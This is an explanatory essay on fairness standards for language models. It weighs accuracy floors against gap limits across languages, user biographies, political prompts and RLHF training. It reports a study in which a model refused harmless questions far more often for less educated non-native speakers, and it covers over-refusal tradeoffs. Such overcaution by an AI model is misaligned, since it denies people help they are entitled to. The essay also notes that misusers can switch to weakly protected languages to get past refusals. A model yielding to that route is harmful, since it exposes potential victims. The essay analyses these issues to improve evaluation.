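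The choice of measure matters even more for medical help. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations with patients, graded against criteria written by experts. The criteria cover communication as well as safety and accuracy, so the score doesn't mean that a third of patients got bad advice. But it also means that clear explanations can offset a missed emergency in the total. A floor would protect patients better if it applied only to serious errors, such as failing to send someone with signs of a stroke to hospital.

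Improvements in English usually shouldn't wait until other languages catch up, because a minimum standard that blocks a release can hurt the group it is meant to protect. That risk is greater for a frontier model than for most products, since one model serves everybody and delaying better English also delays any improvement in Yoruba.

A rule that no language may get worse would avoid this problem, but it would have to allow small drops in measured accuracy. Suppose a tester uses 1,000 new questions in each of 42 languages each time, and the old and new models would both get 94% right on average in every language. About half the languages will show a drop by chance. If the rule allows drops of up to three points, the chance of a false alarm in at least one language falls to a little under 10%.

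The argument for waiting is stronger when users compete. If translators in Lagos and London bid for the same online work, and a model gets much better at helping one group, the other loses jobs, as in the hiring example. But a frontier model also helps people with many things that nobody competes for, and they would lose all of that help if the whole model were held back.

### The same question from a different person

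A request shows which language the user is writing in, but a model may also react to what it believes about the user, as *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) showed. Researchers put short biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the supposed user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. Every model tested did worse for supposed users with less education or weaker English, and worst for those with both. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Country of origin made much less difference for supposed users with more formal education.

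Those models are long out of date. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects when it ran without product instructions. That is encouraging, but the tests varied the requests' subjects, not how the user was described, so they don't show whether a user's biography would still change the answer.

This kind of gap is the easiest to condemn. The model clearly can answer the question correctly, since it does so for somebody else, and it could give the less educated user the same answer without making anyone worse off. A gap limit close to zero is therefore reasonable for accuracy on identical questions. A developer could meet it by giving graduates more wrong answers, but that would take deliberate effort and harm them. The limit shouldn't cover style, since the user may want a simpler explanation.

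Biographies are a somewhat artificial test, because few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with one. Real users reveal their schooling through spelling, vocabulary and what they leave out. A vague question can be harder to answer whoever asks it, so real gaps might be larger or smaller than the experiment suggests. A developer would also need different remedies for different causes, because teaching the model to ask a follow-up question might help with vagueness but wouldn't stop it from condescending to people.

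OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used a more natural cue, varying only the user's first name. Earlier research had mostly looked at fairness to third parties, such as job candidates ranked by a model, but people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The researchers could compare only single replies, because once the first reply differs, the user's next message might differ too. They found no difference in overall quality by name, and where the name did change the answer, less than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The paper notes that even a rare effect can matter with hundreds of millions of users, because it may reinforce stereotypes overall without any one person noticing.

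Anthropic still tests third-person fairness with BBQ, which asks questions about people of different ages, races, sexes and so on. The results again show that a small gap can accompany poor performance. On questions that contain enough information to answer, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.4% of the time with a bias score of 1.77%, where zero means that its errors don't lean toward or away from stereotypes. Claude Opus 5 was right 82.1% of the time with a score of −2.00%. A limit on the size of the bias would slightly favor Sonnet 5, even though it makes about 50% more errors. Mythos 5.1 was better on both counts, at 89.9% and −0.91%.

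### Refusing dangerous requests

When somebody asks for help with a crime, the person who benefits from a weak refusal can choose the language. Write $h_l$ for the share of dangerous requests that a model handles safely in language $l$. A misuser who is able to switch languages faces a protection rate of only

$$\min_l h_l$$

Suppose a model handles 99% of harmful requests safely in each of 20 languages and 80% in another. The average is 98.1%, but someone who makes these requests in the weakest language succeeds one time in five. Raising the other 20 languages to 99.9% would improve the average but would not stop that person. The victim may well be an English speaker who doesn't speak the weakest language.

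The weakest refusals in any language therefore set the level of protection for everyone, so developers have a reason to raise that minimum whether or not they think the worst-off should have priority. An equality standard makes little sense here, because developers could meet it by weakening refusals in English, which would protect nobody and would help misusers who don't bother to switch languages.

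The formula is somewhat too pessimistic, because not every person trying to misuse a model will try other languages, and dangerous advice in a language the model handles badly may be wrong. But such errors are an unreliable safeguard, and they become less reliable as models learn more languages.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, cites emerging evidence in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training data.

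Some of the evidence comes from a joint test by government AI institutes. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The aim was to find out whether and how test results change with the language (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covers two open-weight models, ten languages including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and more than 6,000 translated prompts. Safety varied with both the language and the type of harm.

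So did the reliability of the AI graders when the institutes compared them with human reviewers, which is awkward for anyone who wants to enforce a floor. If a grader wrongly passes a share $m$ of the unsafe answers in some language and makes no other mistakes, the measured rate is

$$h + m(1-h)$$

If a model handles 90% of dangerous requests safely and the grader misses half of the unsafe answers, the model appears to score 95%. The grader is plausibly least accurate in the same languages where the model's refusals are weakest, so these errors would hide the problem where it is worst. Human reviewers who speak the language are expensive, but somebody has to check the grader's ratings against theirs.

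Anthropic tests refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and pools the results. The table shows the pooled results for the model on its own and on the claude.ai website, where it also has Anthropic's instructions.

| Model | Dangerous requests handled safely, plain | On claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, plain | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
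| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The bound from earlier is informative here because there are only seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1 on claude.ai failed at most 3.3% of the time (7 × 0.47%) in any language. It would meet a 96% floor in all seven even if every failure had been in one language. For the plain model, the same calculation gives a minimum success rate of only 63% in any language. If six of its languages were at 97%, the seventh would be at about 81%.

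The plain model's result looks worse than it is, because the grading was deliberately strict and many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The tests also left out safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. But all seven languages have very large numbers of speakers, and the evidence of weakness is strongest for languages with fewer speakers, so these results can't show that the model meets a minimum standard in a language such as Yoruba.

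A minimum standard for handling dangerous requests safely needs to be paired with one for answering harmless requests. Otherwise, a developer could meet the safety standard by having the model refuse almost everything in a language it handles poorly. Suppose a million requests arrive in that language and 100 of them are dangerous. A cruder filter raises safe handling from 90% to 99%, which stops nine more dangerous requests, but it also raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 5%, which turns away another 40,000. Everyone benefits from the added protection, but only speakers of that language face the extra refusals. Requiring the model to answer at least, say, 98% of harmless requests in every language would push the developer to improve its training data instead.

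A minimum standard for handling dangerous requests safely doesn't have to conflict with one for answering harmless requests. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handled more dangerous requests safely than Opus 5 did and also refused fewer harmless ones.

### Political even-handedness

Politics is different because the groups are opponents. If a model writes excellent speeches for one party and mediocre ones for the other, a minimum standard of "mediocre" doesn't protect the second party, which loses votes because of the difference. Persuasion is a positional good, so making the better speeches worse helps the other side. Politics is therefore one of the few areas where there is some case for leveling down, and where the standard should aim for equality itself.

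Anthropic measures this with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics. A Claude model judges whether the two answers in each pair are comparable in depth and quality. Without product instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. If each pair counts once, Mythos 5.1 had about 23 uneven pairs, down from about 69 for Mythos 5. Much of the improvement came from requests to write funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user.

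A model could get a perfect score by refusing everybody, so Anthropic also reports refusals, which fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The score also doesn't show which side the model favors. It would be the same whether the 23 uneven pairs split 12 to 11 between left and right or all favored one side, but only the second result would show a consistent lean, though a small one. BBQ's bias score has a sign for this reason, and a gap limit for politics should have one too. The limit would also need some way to deal with views that don't fit on either side of a pair. And since the grader comes from the same developer as the model, it may share the model's blind spots, which reviewers from both sides could check for on a sample.

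The US government has made political neutrality a condition of purchase for language models. A July 2025 executive order set out two "Unbiased AI Principles", and a December memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies how to apply them. The first principle requires a model to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be neutral and nonpartisan, and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

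Agencies must get enough information from a vendor to determine whether a model complies. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes this as telling vendors to measure their models' political bias. The requirement also affects existing contracts, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal policies, according to Government Executive (2025). The Department of Energy (2026) says in a letter on its own purchasing that agencies must enforce the principles.

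Neither principle sets a numerical limit, so vendors at 98.3% and 94.9% could both claim to be neutral, and a contracting officer would have no stated threshold for disputing either claim. The part about developers also depends on intent, so an unintended lean would have to fall under the broader demand for neutrality.

Equal treatment and truthfulness can conflict. If two users want confirmation that rival candidates won the same election, a truthful model can agree with at most one of them. Equal treatment makes sense when two people want help arguing for different tax rates, because both can get a good essay. On factual questions, it would require the model to be equally inaccurate for everyone. Standards should therefore limit gaps in the quality of help with contested opinions, but only set a minimum accuracy for factual questions.

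### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Developers teach a model how to behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that get a high reward. With a single reward model, a minority's preferences can have almost no effect on what the language model learns.

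Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. The usual reward model gives A a reward that is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, higher than B's, as though everyone mildly preferred A. RLHF balances the reward against a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A $4^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. At $\beta = 0.25$, it gives A 256 times as often, even though 20% of people prefer B.

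*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward model can't align a language model with diverse preferences, and applies maximin instead. If $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$ and $\pi$ is the language model, the goal is

$$\max_\pi \ \min_g \ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_g] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the last term is the penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training works as follows:

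1. If nobody has recorded which group each person belongs to, start with a guess, train a reward model for each group, and move each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices. Repeat until the groups settle.
2. Measure the average reward that the current language model earns from each group.
3. Adjust the language model to raise the reward for the group with the lowest average.
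4. Go back to step 2.

The first step matters for frontier models because it finds groups that nobody had identified in advance. In the paper's tests, the method raised win rates (the share of comparisons its answers won) by more than 16% on average and more than 33% for minority groups, compared with ordinary RLHF, and the majority did no worse. That can't hold in general, because some preferences are opposed, so the result probably reflects how compatible the groups' preferences were in these tests.

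The trade-off appears when groups want different things. In this example, 80% of the people asking a tax question are accountants and 20% are not, and each group gives three possible answers a rating out of ten.

| Answer | Accountants | Everyone else | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Plain | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Very simple | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 3 |

Ordinary training favors the technical answer. If the model has to give everyone the same answer, maximin favors the plain one, which raises the lowest rating by four points and lowers the average by 0.8 points.

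But a reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another, so adding six points to every rating from the second group, making them 8, 12 and 14, would fit that group's choices equally well. The lowest ratings for the three answers would then be 8, 7 and 3, and maximin would pick the technical answer, which the second group likes least. Identifying the worst-off group requires a common scale for the groups' rewards, which comparisons alone can't provide.

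Later methods need less computation but still have this difficulty to some extent. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains directly on the comparisons, without reward models, and, like group DRO, gives more weight to groups with a high loss. In tests on survey questions from several countries, it improved results for the worst-served group and made the groups' losses more even.

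*MPO* (2025) avoids most of the training. The developer starts with a separate model $\pi_g$ for each group's preferences and combines them in proportion to

$$\prod_g \pi_g^{\lambda_g}$$

where the weights $\lambda_g$ add up to one and the method chooses them to favor the worst-off. If one model gives answer A 90% of the time and the other gives it 20% of the time, equal weights produce A 60% of the time. The paper reports results as good as or better than existing methods' at much lower computational cost.

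All of these methods look for one compromise, but a chatbot often doesn't need one, because it can give the accountant the technical answer and everybody else the plain one. The conflict in the table then disappears, as it did in the scan example once the model could distinguish the groups. It is safer to adapt to what users ask for than to who they seem to be, because guessing who they are can lead to patronizing answers, which is roughly what happened in the experiment with biographies.

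### Choosing a rule without knowing your place

Developers could also ask people which rule they want. Laura Weidinger and colleagues did this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), five experiments with 2,508 participants. Each participant belonged to a group in which some members started out better placed than others. They chose whether the group's AI assistant would help the worst-off member or raise the group's total the most. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others chose without knowing it, behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance.

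People behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew their own position. Neither their attitude to risk nor their politics adequately explained this, and they were more likely to mention fairness as their reason. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

This supports giving priority to the worst-served group over maximizing the average. It tells us less about whether to choose a gap limit or a floor, because neither was an option. Older experiments, reported in Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992), offered more options. Small groups had to agree on a rule for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. Most chose to maximize the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to make the lowest income as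 high as possible. People may feel differently about being misunderstood by a machine than about income. Still, when groups could choose either a gap limit or a floor, most chose the floor.

### Two clauses for a behavior specification

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for consistent standards and rules out discrimination on irrelevant grounds. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to serve people across political divides fairly, much as a judge or a civil servant should. These are closer to an equality standard than to a floor, but they concern how the model treats people, and they don't set a number for how well it must work for them. A developer that wanted to promise something checkable could add a clause about results. A gap limit might read:

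> On each listed task, the model's accuracy in any listed language will be no more than five percentage points below its accuracy in the language it handles best.

A floor might read:

> On each listed task, the model will be at least 85% accurate in every listed language. Before each release, the developer will show this with 95% confidence, using questions that fluent speakers have checked.

Suppose the current model scores 93% in English, 89% in Hindi and 80% in Yoruba, and the developer is considering four possible replacements.

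| Replacement | English | Hindi | Yoruba | Gap clause | Floor clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 97% | 94% | 88% | Fails | Passes |
| K | 91% | 90% | 88% | Passes | Passes |
| L | 84% | 82% | 80% | Passes | Fails |
| M | 98% | 96% | 94% | Passes | Passes |

The gap clause blocks J, even though J is better than the current model in every language and has a smaller gap. It allows L, which isn't better than the current model in any language.

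K is J with less computation in English and Hindi. Leveling down is unusually easy with frontier models because developers can adjust how much computation a model uses for each answer. On one test of long office projects, for example, Fable 5.1's rating was 1,694 at the maximum effort setting and 1,611 at the high setting. A developer with J could comply with the gap clause in an afternoon by reducing the computation used for English and Hindi answers, but Yoruba speakers would gain nothing. Under the floor clause, a developer whose model fell short in Yoruba could try using more computation for Yoruba answers until it found a better fix.

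The floor clause also has a weakness. It would let English improve to 99.9% while Yoruba stayed at 88% indefinitely. Raising the floor with each release would prevent that. Compliance also takes work to prove. If the true figure for Yoruba is 88%, the developer needs about 1,100 checked questions to have a 90% chance of passing.

Both clauses depend on the list of languages, and a developer could comply by taking Yoruba off it. For factual help, a regulator could respond by requiring the list to include every language with more than a certain number of users. For dangerous requests, the minimum has to cover every language in which the model can give useful help, including those the developer doesn't advertise, because someone trying to misuse the model can choose a language that few ordinary customers use.
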